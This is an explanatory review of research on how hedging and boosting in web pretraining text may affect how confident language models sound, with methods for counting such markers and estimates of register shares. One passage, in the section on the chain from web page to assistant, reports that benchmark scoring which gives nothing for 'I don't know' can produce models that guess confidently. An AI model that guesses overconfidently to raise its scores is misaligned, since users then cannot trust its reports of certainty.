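# How hedged and assertive writing in pretraining data affects how confident language models sound

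## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from a very large collection of existing writing, mostly from the web. Some of the people who wrote this text qualified nearly every claim, while others stated opinions as fact. Researchers want to know whether, and how much, the balance of cautious and assertive writing in the training text affects how certain a model sounds.

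*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives three ways to state the capital of Mauritania: "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", "It's Nouakchott", and "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott". All three name the same city and differ only in how committed the writer sounds. The question is which version a model will produce when a user asks for the capital, and why. This is easy to guess for a capital city, since web pages rarely express doubt about one. It is much harder to guess for a question such as whether a supplement improves sleep, where some pages hedge, others insist, and the model's answer could take its tone from either.

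### Hedges, boosters and bare assertions

Epistemic markers are words or phrases that show how sure a writer is of a claim ("maybe", "certain") or where the claim comes from ("according to Wikipedia"). A marker that weakens the writer's commitment to the claim is a hedge, and one that strengthens it is a booster, though Zhou and colleagues call them weakeners and strengtheners. A claim with no hedge or booster is a bare assertion.

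Readers treat the bare version much like a boosted one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States questions about obscure capitals, each with only the opening words of an answer from a fictional AI agent called Marvin, and had them choose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up. Participants relied on bare openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on boosted ones. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The sample is small and the setting is a game, but the gap between bare and hedged openings is very wide. A corpus can therefore be highly assertive while containing few boosters.

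The term "hedge" originally referred to words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy", as Lakoff (1973) put it in *Hedges*, a paper about categories with blurred edges. Someone might call a penguin "sort of" a bird because it is a less clear example of the category than a robin, without having any doubts about penguins. Lakoff's list of hedges includes "sort of" and "roughly", but also "very" and "really", which researchers today would usually class as boosters.

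Later linguists defined hedges by the writer's attitude to a claim rather than by their effect on a category. In *Stance and engagement*, Hyland (2005) studied 240 research articles from eight disciplines and described hedges, such as "possible", "might" and "perhaps", as devices writers use to withhold full commitment to a claim. Boosters, such as "clearly" and "obviously", express certainty. Research on language models mostly follows Hyland's sense, though "sort of" still complicates word counts.

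Markers also cluster by kind of text. A register is a variety of text tied to a situation of use, such as news, forum discussion or instructions. The epistemic register of a body of text is how firmly or tentatively it typically states its claims. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) quotes a biology textbook in which a process "occurs through protein synthesis" and a biology article in which "it therefore seems likely" that certain genes "may contribute" to a mechanism. The textbook's author need not be more confident than the article's, because textbooks mostly organize knowledge that the field already accepts, whereas the author of an article has to persuade experts who may object.

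### Why a hedge is not always a report of doubt

Hyland found that hedges serve three purposes in academic writing. They make claims precise, since "X may cause Y" is the accurate sentence when the evidence supports nothing stronger. They protect the researcher, who loses less if a claim that begins "it appears that" is later overturned, partly because the phrase leaves the researcher out of the sentence. They are also courteous, because "we suggest" presents a claim as one position that colleagues are competent to judge, while a flat assertion leaves them nothing to do except accept it. A single "may" can serve all three purposes at once, and Hyland warns that it is often impossible to tell which one the writer had in mind.

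Of these, only precision gives the reader much information about the state of the evidence. A writer who is quite sure may still put "I think" in front of a criticism to soften it. One sociologist told Hyland of wanting to sound strong and committed "even when I'm uncertain", and another remarked that nobody knows the work of people who use words like "suggest". A biologist described the reverse pressure, saying that colleagues who commit firmly to a position may not get published. So the markers in a text reflect both what its author knew and what the author's community rewards.

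Training text doesn't label which hedges express doubt and which are only polite. A model can therefore learn exactly where writers put "perhaps" without learning any connection between the word and the chance that the claim is wrong.

### What a base model takes from its text

Developers build a modern assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large corpus, and the training procedure adjusts it to give more probability to the token that came next. This produces a base model, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as an approximation to the distribution of its training text. Post-training then uses instructions, human preferences or other rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. Nearly everyone who chats with a language model is using one that has gone through both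 stages.

Next-token prediction pushes a base model towards the frequencies of its text, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that after some particular opening, 30% of writers hedge and 70% do not, and let *q* be the probability that the model gives to hedging. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the writer really did, so the average penalty is

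−0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*).

This is smallest at *q* = 0.3, where it is about 0.61. It rises to 0.69 for a model that hedges half the time and 0.76 for one that hedges a tenth of the time, and it is infinite for a model that never hedges. The formula rewards only matching the writers' rate of hedging and has no term for whether the claim is true or the hedge was deserved.

Real hedges are messier than this, because they come in many wordings and can spread over several tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) cover such cases by sorting complete outputs into classes by any chosen rule. If a model puts 70% on its likeliest class in a set of cases where the real text falls into that class only 60% of the time, a simple correction that shifts some probability away from that class would lower the training loss. They prove that the mismatch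 vanishes exactly when no correction of this type helps. They then assume, plausibly, that pretraining leaves no such easy improvement available, which they expect to hold when the model can predict, before the first word, which class its own output will fall into.

The rule could just as well sort outputs into hedged, bare and boosted. But Nakkiran and colleagues sorted answers by meaning in their experiments, so applying the rule to hedging is an inference. This inference seems most reliable for hedges that open a sentence, where the choice to hedge comes early.

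More direct comparisons also put base models close to human writing. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings from news, fiction, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. In all five genres, the base models' continuations shared longer word-for-word stretches with a large index of public text than the post-trained continuations did. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 matched a human corpus best overall. Both results concern style in general and may not hold for hedging.

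All of this applies within a given context. If forum replies hedge and encyclopedia entries do not, a good base model will hedge when it continues a forum reply but not when it continues an encyclopedia entry, and its overall rate of hedging will depend on what people ask it to continue. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that ordinary requests lead models to draw on a narrow, formal and explanatory part of the training text. On average, the 13 models studied, both base and post-trained, used hedging language at 83% of the human rate and "in conclusion" at about fifty times the human rate. This is a single study by an independent researcher, and its explanation is less certain than its counts. Still, it shows why a gap between a model's overall hedging rate and the corpus average is weak evidence that the model learned the wrong rates.

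### Sounding sure, being sure and being right

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about obscure capitals, and every answer begins "It's definitely". An investigator then asks the model each question twenty more times, and for each question, fourteen of the new answers agree with the original. The investigator also checks the original answers against an atlas and finds that 50 are right.

This invented case involves three quantities. Expressed certainty, or how sure the output sounds to a reader, is close to total. Internal confidence is 70%. Researchers measure it from the model's probabilities or, as here, from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Accuracy is 50%.

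Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model would get about 70 of these 100 questions right, but this one gets 50, so it is overconfident whatever its wording. Faithfulness is agreement between the certainty a model expresses and its internal confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines faithfulness claim by claim and deliberately ignores whether each claim is true. If a model's repeated answers for Barack Obama's birth year split between 1961 and 1962, then "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" is faithful, and so is the same sentence with 1962, the wrong year. In the example of the capitals, changing "definitely" to "probably" would make the answers more faithful without changing how many are right.

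Developers can deliberately change how confident a model sounds. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that measures the confidence behind each of a model's claims, adds a matching hedge, and trains the model on the rewritten answers. The method aims to change the hedges without changing the underlying distribution of answers. Pretraining text might also affect only wording. A corpus with more boosters could make a model sound surer without making its answers more consistent or more often correct. To show an effect on internal confidence or accuracy, researchers have to measure each separately from wording.

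How certain an answer sounds also depends on who is reading. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to give a lower and an upper bound for how likely an AI seemed to think its answer was correct. For English expressions, the bounds were about 23 percentage points apart on average. "Probably" therefore stands for a range, and readers disagree about where that range lies. This makes a single answer weak evidence of a model's confidence style, meaning how much certainty it usually expresses and in what way, which only shows over many prompts.

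### The chain from web page to assistant

Most people are interested in a version of the question that begins with what web readers pay attention to. Perhaps assertive posts get more attention, so training corpora contain more of them and assistants end up sounding too sure. This explanation requires four links to hold, and each can fail separately.

1. Engagement favours some writing. Clicks, votes and shares have to go disproportionately to assertive text, or else to cautious text. This fails if readers respond to something that merely accompanies firmness, such as anger or novelty, or if firmness makes no difference to them.

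2. Selection carries that preference into the corpus. A quality filter, meaning a rule or classifier that decides which crawled documents enter the pretraining corpus, may use popularity as a signal or ignore it. Developers can also reweight the corpus, changing how often training uses documents of a given kind without removing any. A filter that prefers textbook-like prose could shift the balance for reasons unconnected with engagement.

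3. The corpus sets the base model's confidence style. The theory above makes this likely within a given context, but a shift confined to forum posts might never show in answers to factual questions. The most direct test is a data ablation, in which researchers train otherwise identical models on different text and compare what comes out.

4. The style survives post-training. It may not. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, Zhou and colleagues found more hedges than boosters in base models and the reverse after training on human feedback, whereas in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) preference training made a model that describes images hedge more.

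Because the links are separate, evidence for one does not transfer to the next. An experiment might prove that assertive posts get more votes, but this would matter little for a model whose corpus was selected without regard to votes. Nor does an overconfident assistant prove that the web is overconfident. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so a developer who optimises for such tests could end up with a model that guesses confidently even if its corpus was full of careful hedging.

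## Counting hedged and assertive language in a corpus

Researchers need to measure how much hedging and boosting each body of text contains to test claims about the steps from web page to assistant, for example that voters favour assertive posts or that a filter drops cautious ones. The usual measure is a marker rate, such as the number of hedges per million words.

Estimating how often a corpus uses hedged or assertive language takes five steps. The investigator samples documents from each register separately, chooses an instrument for finding or rating certainty, and checks it by hand on text from those same registers. The investigator then divides the count by the length of the text and reports how far off the result might be. Sampling by register helps distinguish a change in how people write from a change in the mix of documents. If this year's crawl has more forum posts and fewer news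 stories than last year's, its overall hedging rate may change even though forum users and journalists write exactly as before.

### Word lists

The simplest way to count this language is to have a program search for words and phrases from a list. Many such lists come from research on academic English. Hyland applied his own categories to 240 dissertations by students in Hong Kong, about four million words in all. Pei and Jurgens (2021) took the hedge words for *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* from a book Hyland published in 2005.

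Lists of hedges vary widely in size. The default list in *HDG Hedges*, a page of documentation for a tool that tags linguistic features, has 12 single words plus a few phrases such as "sort of", and leaves out "may" and "might". In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) merged two earlier lists into one of 536 terms. Three of them then sorted the terms by meaning and found that only 386 signalled doubt, while 46, including "definitely" and "always", signalled certainty and 104 did neither. The list also contains "or" and "if", which are common enough in ordinary prose to dominate the count.

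A list also needs matching rules. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses fairly typical ones to score models' explanations of moral verdicts. An entry such as "seem*" is a stem, so it matches "seems", "seemed" and "seemingly". Other entries match only whole words, so "may" doesn't match inside "maybe". The program ignores capitalization, so on the open web it would count the month of May as a hedge.

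The same rules handle negation by discarding any marker with "not", "never" or a similar word among the three words before it, so "not clearly" counts as neither a hedge nor a booster. *A Lexicon-Based Approach for Detecting Hedges in Informal Text* (Islam, Xiao and Mercer, 2020) instead treats a booster after "not" or "without" as a hedge, because "I'm not sure" expresses doubt. People often write "not sure" in casual text, so the choice of rule could noticeably change a forum's hedging rate.

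Many hedge words also have other meanings. "May" can give permission as well as express possibility. Ulinski, Benjamin and Hirschberg (2018), in *Using Hedge Detection to Improve Committed Belief Tagging*, compiled 117 possible hedges for use on forum posts and wrote grammatical tests for the ambiguous ones. "About" is a hedge in "about 10 million packages" but a preposition in "talk about Mark". "Appear" is a hedge when another verb depends on it, as in "appears to be a bug", but not when it describes a man appearing in a doorway. "Like" is harder to classify. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, studied people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon, where "he like went over" contains a hedge and "it's like an open elevator" contains a comparison. The unclear cases might be settled by the speaker's stress and timing, which written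 text doesn't record.

The best way to correct errors in a list of hedge words is to read the passages it matches. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, then read 200 random uses and found that none was a hedge. Most were plain judgments, such as "Your reaction is reasonable".

Even a clean list of hedges captures only part of how certain a text sounds to readers. Pei and Jurgens had trained annotators rate the certainty expressed in scientific findings on a six-point scale. The number of hedges in a finding correlated only moderately with these ratings (r = 0.55), accounting for about 30% of the variation. The sample also favoured hedge counts, since half of the findings in the first and largest batch were chosen to contain hedges. On randomly drawn findings, where hedges are scarcer, predictions from a simple model using only hedge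 words had a correlation of −0.02 with the ratings. One sentence from their data, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", expresses strong doubt without using any word from the list.

### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from sentences that people have labelled, so it can pick up combinations of words that a list would miss. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes the competition that produced the best-known labelled collection. Linguists marked cues of uncertainty in biomedical writing and Wikipedia paragraphs, and any sentence with at least one cue counted as uncertain. A cue could be a whole phrase. In "raises the question of cystitis", neither "raises" nor "question" expresses doubt on its own, but the phrase means much the same as "suggests".

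The organisers scored each system on precision, the share of flagged sentences that were uncertain, and recall, the share of uncertain sentences that the system flagged. F1 combines the two into one number that is low if either one is. The best F1 was 86.4 on biomedical articles but only 60.2 on Wikipedia.

Part of the gap arises because the linguists labeled something different on Wikipedia. They marked "weasel words", which sound informative but leave the claim vague or unsupported, as in "some people claim". The category can include "clearly", "obviously" and superlatives such as "best". These words all make a claim sound stronger, so a detector trained on weasel labels might classify a boastful page as full of uncertainty.

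Hedge detectors also become less accurate on kinds of text they weren't trained on. In *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) rebuilt the system that had won on Wikipedia and trained it on the biomedical sentences, where it reached an F1 of 88. Its F1 fell to 60 on abstracts and newspaper articles about genetically modified food. Adding the Wikipedia sentences to its training data made it worse overall, because recall rose to 93% but only 21% of the sentences it flagged were uncertain. Choi and colleagues had checked the detector by hand, so they knew not to draw conclusions from its counts.

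A detector can also give a graded score. Pei and Jurgens trained theirs to predict the six-point ratings, and the best version reached a correlation of about 0.70. The average over five training runs was 0.63. On randomly drawn findings the average was 0.57, which is a better guide to how such a detector would perform on a whole corpus.

They also trained a detector for six aspects of a finding: its numbers, extent of effect, probability, conditions, the writer's framing, and any suggestions for action. Doubt about probability lowered a finding's overall rating sharply, while doubt about a number barely lowered it. A marker count gives "approximately 250 individuals" the same weight as "could possibly cure cancer", although readers weigh the two hedges differently. Both detectors were trained on scientific findings, so anyone using them on product reviews would need new labels, at least to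 check their accuracy.

### Language models as judges

An investigator can also ask a language model to list the hedges in a passage, rate how certain it sounds, or choose the more certain of two passages. This needs little or no labelled data, and a model can respond to context that no word list covers. Comparing pairs also needs no fixed scale, but the investigator still has to check the model's choices against human ones, and Belem and colleagues found low agreement among people making such comparisons.

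Paige and colleagues tested this approach on their cartoon narratives. Given three examples, GPT-4o found 85% of the hedges, but only 61% of what it flagged was correct. BERT, a much smaller and older model that they had trained on labelled transcripts, found 93% of the hedges, and 88% of what it flagged was correct. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. But in a sample of GPT-4o's errors, more than half of the false alarms were hesitations such as "uh", which the researchers had decided not to count as hedges. A more capable model could make the same mistake if its instructions didn't say to exclude hesitations.

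Model judges can also be biased in one direction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used GPT-4.1-mini to sort free-form moral advice into verdicts. On a test sample, it labeled 40% of the advice "no verdict", compared with 15–19% for human readers, probably because it misclassified hedged advice as declining to give a verdict. This bias would make a cautious corpus look more noncommittal than it is. Another model or prompt might be biased differently, so an investigator should use the same model and prompt for every register.

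### The problem of bare assertions

Searching a corpus with a word list will flag "may" as a hedge in "the supplement may improve sleep" and "clearly" as a booster in "the supplement clearly improves sleep". It will flag nothing in "the supplement improves sleep", even though readers treat that sentence much like the one with "clearly".

Subtracting hedges from boosters does not solve this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's score is

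net stance = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / words.

A page scores 0 whether it contains only claims without hedges or boosters, five hedges and five boosters, or only questions.

A better measure counts claims instead of words. The investigator identifies the clauses that assert something and calculates what share of them are hedged, boosted or bare. Ulinski and colleagues used a collection of forum posts with similar labels. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is a committed belief, "It could rain tomorrow" is a non-committed one, and "Channel 6 said it could rain tomorrow" only reports someone else's belief. After excluding non-beliefs such as questions and hopes, 4,299 of the 4,748 labelled propositions, or 91%, were committed beliefs, about which a hedge count gives very little information.

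Sorting claims automatically is difficult, however. Their tagger had an F1 of about 72 for committed beliefs but only 24 for non-committed ones. A dictionary of hedges raised the lower figure to 26, and adding the grammatical tests raised it to 30. An investigator also can't treat every clause without a marker as certain, because the sentence about further research would then count as confident. Someone has to read a sample of the unmarked clauses to find out how many sound sure.

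### From raw hits to a corrected rate

In an invented example, a word list gets 4,000 hits in 10 million words of news, a raw rate of 400 per million. The investigator reads a random sample of the hits and finds that 80% are real hedges, so precision is 0.8. Measuring recall takes a different sample, because the hits exclude any hedges the list missed. The investigator reads random passages in full, marks every hedge, and finds that the list caught 70% of them, so recall is 0.7.

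About 4,000 × 0.8 = 3,200 of the hits are therefore real, and these make up 70% of all the hedges in the text. The corrected total is

4,000 × 0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 4,571 hedges, or 457 per million words.

Now suppose forum users hedge at the same rate as news writers, 457 times per million words, but often with "idk", "kinda" or "or something", which aren't on the list. Precision is still 0.8, but recall is only 0.5. The list would then get 457 × 0.5 / 0.8 ≈ 286 hits per million words in forums, against 400 in news, so forums would seem 29% less hedged. Applying the news correction to both registers would leave this gap in place, so each register needs its own hand check.

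Something similar happened in the 2010 competition. The test sets that Farkas and colleagues prepared had uncertain sentences at a rate of 16% in biomedical articles and 23% in Wikipedia. The system that won on Wikipedia had 69% precision and 91% recall on the biomedical set, but 72% precision and 52% recall on Wikipedia. Working backwards from these figures, it must have flagged about 21% of the biomedical sentences and 17% of the Wikipedia ones. Its raw counts put the two sources in the wrong order. (The organisers had picked Wikipedia paragraphs partly for their weasel words, so 23% is not the rate for Wikipedia as a whole, but the reversal does not depend on that.)

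The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of precision and recall used to calculate it. If the investigator in the invented example estimated precision from 200 hits and recall from 200 real hedges, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 405 to 510 per million. Smaller samples leave much more uncertainty. The abstracts that Choi and colleagues labelled by hand contained only about 15 uncertain sentences, too few to distinguish a recall of 50% from one of 85%.

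People also disagree about what counts as a hedge. Islam and colleagues had three researchers label 3,000 sentences from interviews with survivors of the Rwandan genocide. At least two of the three labeled 247 sentences as hedged, and at least one labeled 604. Their detector flagged about 680 sentences, with a precision of 32% by the stricter standard and 58% by the looser one. Corrected for the detector's errors, the hedging rate is either 8% or 20% of sentences, depending on the standard, and more data would not settle which is right. An investigator has to choose the standard before counting and use it for every register.

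### Other faults to check for

Sentence length can distort a comparison even when hedges are detected accurately. If each word has a 0.5% chance of being a hedge, a 10-word sentence has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 5% chance of containing one, and a 30-word sentence has a 14% chance. A register with 30-word sentences would therefore seem almost three times as cautious as one with 10-word sentences if we measured the share of sentences that contain a hedge. Choi and colleagues saw a related effect in their detector. The sentences it wrongly flagged as uncertain averaged 35 words, while the uncertain sentences it missed averaged 22.

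Hedging rates per word can be misleading for short documents. A single "maybe" in a ten-word comment is a rate of 100,000 per million words, so averaging the rates of individual comments gives unstable results. It is safer to divide the total number of hedges in a register by its total number of words. The margin of error should come from resampling whole documents, because one writer can fill a long post with "I think".

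Hedged or assertive words in a quotation may reflect the speaker's certainty rather than the writer's. For example, a journalist who is sure of a story may quote a scientist who says that a drug "might" work. A study of how journalists write should leave the quotation out, but a study of training text should probably keep it, since a model in pretraining has to predict quoted words like any others.

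Boilerplate, the standard text that a site repeats across its pages, also contains markers, such as the "may" in "this page may contain affiliate links". Choi and colleagues found reprint notices in the pages they collected from campaign websites. In longer documents, they skipped the first 50 words and kept the next 200. They also removed near-duplicates, because a press release republished by 500 sites adds 500 copies of every booster in it. A study of pretraining should count markers after any deduplication the developers did, since the model was trained on the text that remained.

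Word lists built for academic prose can both overcount and undercount hedges on the web. "Suggest" and "or" are reasonable cues in a biomedical article, and annotators in the 2010 competition marked both. On a shopping site, "suggest" may introduce a product and "or" may separate two colours, while the list misses a reviewer's "idk". These errors can cancel out, so a list with 50% precision and 50% recall on one register gives exactly the right total there but may be badly wrong on another.

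## How hedging differs across the kinds of text on the web

The average hedging rate of a web crawl depends on how much people hedge in each register and how much of the crawl each register makes up. Researchers have good estimates of each register's share of the English web, but their evidence on hedging is less complete. They have detailed counts for academic prose, some findings about news and question sites, and very little about the advertising and opinion that fill much of the web.

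### How much of each register a crawl contains

The CORE scheme sorts web pages into nine main registers and 25 subregisters. Linguists built it to cover the full range of English web pages, whereas earlier schemes began with a list of page types that researchers expected to find. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used its labels to divide the English part of HPLT v2, a public collection of pages from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. In the deduplicated version, the main registers have roughly these sizes:

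| Main register | Typical pages | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Discussion forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 |
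| How-to and instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

These add up to about 2.85 trillion tokens. Commercial pages make up about 15% of the total and have a third more tokens than forum discussions. The news subregister has 404 billion tokens, about three-quarters as many as the whole narrative register.

These shares are approximate because the labels overlap. A classifier assigns the labels and can give a page several or none. Pages labeled as both instructions and informational description total 70 billion tokens. One subregister of informational description, for pages that describe a thing or a person, has 781 billion tokens, more than the 695 billion counted for informational description as a whole. The two counts must treat some pages differently, perhaps those with more than one label.

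The main registers are also broad. Research articles, textbooks and wikis would probably all count as informational description, yet Hyland found hedges almost three times as common in research articles as in textbooks from the same disciplines. Two crawls with the same share of informational description could therefore contain quite different amounts of hedging. Myntti and colleagues did not count hedges because they aimed to compare the benchmark scores of models trained on different registers.

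### News and encyclopedias

Choi and colleagues review a long disagreement among linguists over whether journalists remove hedges when they write about science. In 1986, Fahnestock compared scientific papers with popular accounts of the same work and found that the hedges tended to disappear, but in 1999 Varttala found that popular medical articles hedged too. In their own small sample of sentences about genetically modified food, Choi and colleagues judged 28% of 78 newspaper sentences uncertain, against 20% of 75 sentences from scientific abstracts. With samples this small, the true rate for newspapers could be anywhere from about 5 points below the rate for abstracts to 22 points above it.

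In a much larger comparison, Pei and Jurgens searched news stories and the abstracts of the papers they covered for sentences that shared enough words to be reporting the same finding. They found 6,586 pairs, and 63 of the 70 they checked by hand were correct matches. Their trained detector rated the news version as less certain on average, even after they controlled for field, sentence length and readability.

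Journalists were more often vague than researchers about numbers, probabilities and the size of an effect. Pei and Jurgens suggest that a word like "roughly" may suit a general audience better than an exact figure. But journalists also tended to drop researchers' expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect". Earlier studies may have disagreed partly because they counted different hedges. A study that mostly counted phrases like "we suspect" would find fewer hedges in news stories than in papers, while one that counted words like "roughly" and "about" would find more.

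The result covers only science stories in US outlets, and only sentences with a verb such as "find" or "conclude". Most news is about other subjects. Match reports and crime stories may hedge much more or much less, and neither study gives a rate for them.

The Wikipedia paragraphs from the 2010 hedge-detection competition can't be used to estimate how often encyclopedias hedge, because the organisers chose them partly for vague wording.

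### People who ask and people who answer

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) found signs that people who ask questions on question sites sound surer than people who answer them, though one might expect the reverse. The finding came from an attempt to explain a strange result about prompts.

Researchers had language models complete answers to trivia questions from openings such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's". They used 50 openings, most of them hedged or boosted, and 653 questions from four sources. GPT-3 was right more often after hedges (47%) than after boosters (40%). On one set of trivia questions, it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Accuracy was lowest after openings with verbs that presuppose the claim is true, such as "know" and "realize". On questions about capital cities,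 accuracy fell to 14% after "We realize it's", though many other openings gave perfect scores on the same questions.

Zhou and colleagues then tried five more models on one of the question sets. All but the smallest did better with hedged openings, although the gap for GPT-4 was only about three points (82% against 79%). These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and the effect may be weaker or absent in current ones.

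On three of the four question sets, when GPT-3 answered correctly, it assigned the correct answer slightly less probability after a hedge than after a booster. It also spread the remaining probability more evenly over the alternatives.

To look for a cause, the researchers counted a dozen phrases in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. Boosters such as "I'm sure" and "I know" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Hedges such as "I think" and "it could be" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. If a model has learned that boosters are more common in questions and hedges in answers, then "I'm certain it's" may be a poor cue for a correct answer.

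The difference in hedges is better supported than the difference in boosters. The appendix gives a count for each phrase, and "I know" accounts for nearly all of the difference in boosters, with 245 uses per million words in questions and 69 in answers. Without it, the rates are almost identical, at 34 in questions and 35 in answers, and one booster, "it must be", is more common in answers. "I think" is by far the most frequent hedge, but without it there are still 60 hedges per million words in questions and about 134 in answers. Some of these may not be real hedges, since "it should be" can introduce a correction ("it should be a comma"). Without that phrase as well, hedges are still two and a half times as frequent in answers as in questions.

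The counts clearly show that people hedge more when they answer questions, but not that people who ask them use more boosters in general. The proposed explanation for the prompt results may work for verbs like "know", which were common in questions and also lowered accuracy the most, but it is less convincing for "I'm certain". It also rests on a correlation, because the researchers did not train a model on different text to see whether the effect went away.

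Samples of the posts help explain why the natural guess is wrong. Askers often wrote "I'm sure" to admit ignorance ("I'm sure it's a simple error") or to rule out a possible cause. People who answered often wrote "I think" to be polite ("I think you meant to write"). In both cases, the phrase has little to do with how much the writer knows about the answer.

Even "100%" usually doesn't express certainty. Zhou and colleagues found that most of their openings that contained a percentage worked less well with 100% than with 90%, so they read 100 uses of "100%" in Stack Exchange posts. Only three claimed complete certainty. In 44, the writer negated "100%", and half of those 44 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

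Stack Exchange is also an unusual forum. Much of it is about programming, where a bad answer can fail as soon as someone runs the code, and users vote on each other's posts. People who argue about politics or diets face different pressures, so these counts are no evidence that they hedge in the same way.

### Promotional and opinion pages

None of these studies gives a hedging rate for promotional pages or opinion, which together make up almost 30% of the tokens in the HPLT registers. Choi and colleagues collected text from groups campaigning for and against genetically modified food, but they could not count the hedges because their detector was too inaccurate on similar kinds of text.

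Advertisers have a reason to avoid hedges, so one would expect them to make bare claims such as "the supplement improves sleep". But commercial pages also contain many legal cautions, such as "results may vary". Reviews and opinion blogs could also count as either hedged or assertive, because someone who writes "I think this phone is terrible" uses a hedge but still sounds sure.

The missing hedging rates matter because these registers are large. At 15% of the text, promotional pages would raise the average for the whole crawl by 600 hedges per million words if they contained 5,000 per million rather than 1,000. If the true average were about 6,000, that would be a 10% difference from one unmeasured register.

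### Academic prose

Linguists know far more about hedging in research articles. In 56 articles from eight disciplines, Hyland found 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words. The most frequent were "may", "would" and "possible". Marketing had the highest rate, at 20 per 1,000 words, followed by philosophy at 18.5. Physics and mechanical engineering each had 9.6, and electrical engineering had 8.2.

Hyland's explanation is that physicists and engineers tend to work on a small number of well-defined problems, so their readers already know the background and accept the methods. Readers in marketing or sociology come from more varied fields and share fewer grounds for accepting a claim, so authors have to argue more carefully. A low hedging rate in engineering may reflect readers' shared assumptions as much as the strength of the evidence.

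These rates are thirty times the ones for Stack Exchange, but the two aren't directly comparable because Hyland counted a wide range of hedging devices, while Zhou and colleagues counted five phrases. Even Hyland's own counts for biology differ, from 13,600 hedges per million words in the eight-discipline study to more than 20,000 in his separate study of 26 articles in cell and molecular biology. Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the method stays the same.

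The balance between hedges and boosters, which express confidence, varies by academic field. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, searched 240 articles for more than 200 possible markers and checked every match by hand, so that "show" counted in "the results show" but not in "show all work". In articles from 2020, education had twice as many hedges as boosters (8,810 and 4,390 per million words). Physics had more boosters than hedges (8,400 and 7,060), and so did mechanical engineering. The boosters included "find" and superlatives such as "largest", so part of the difference may come from how often engineers and physicists report measurements.

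How certain a scientific paper sounds also varies with the journal and the size of the research team. Pei and Jurgens applied their detector to about 266,000 findings from abstracts and found more certainty in journals with lower impact factors and in papers with more authors. They suggest that stricter reviewing at prominent journals may make authors word their claims more precisely. They found neither pattern in news coverage.

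### Abstracts and full papers

A crawler that can't get past a journal's paywall may still collect the abstract. If authors state their results more firmly in abstracts than in the rest of the paper, the text collected for training would be more assertive than the full papers.

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, tested whether the strength of a claim differs between sections of an article, using eight MDPI journals in subjects from agronomy to the humanities. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B read each article in full. The prompt asked it to name the main result and then rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the author claimed that result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. Naming the result first made it less likely that the three ratings would refer to different claims.

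In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest in the discussion, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The strongest claims were sometimes in the conclusions and sometimes in the abstract, as in *Healthcare* and *Molecules*. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections had similar ratings. An earlier study of Spanish business journals, which Thelwall cites, also found more hedging in discussions than in conclusions.

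Authors usually discuss the weaknesses of their study in the discussion section, so it makes sense that they sound less sure there. If abstracts are open and full texts are paywalled, the scientific writing that is easiest to collect is also more assertive, at least outside the humanities and social sciences. Thelwall's main concern is that a model could pass this extra confidence on to its users. The effect would be smaller for developers who pay publishers for full texts, and for open-access publishers like MDPI, whose articles anyone can read in full.

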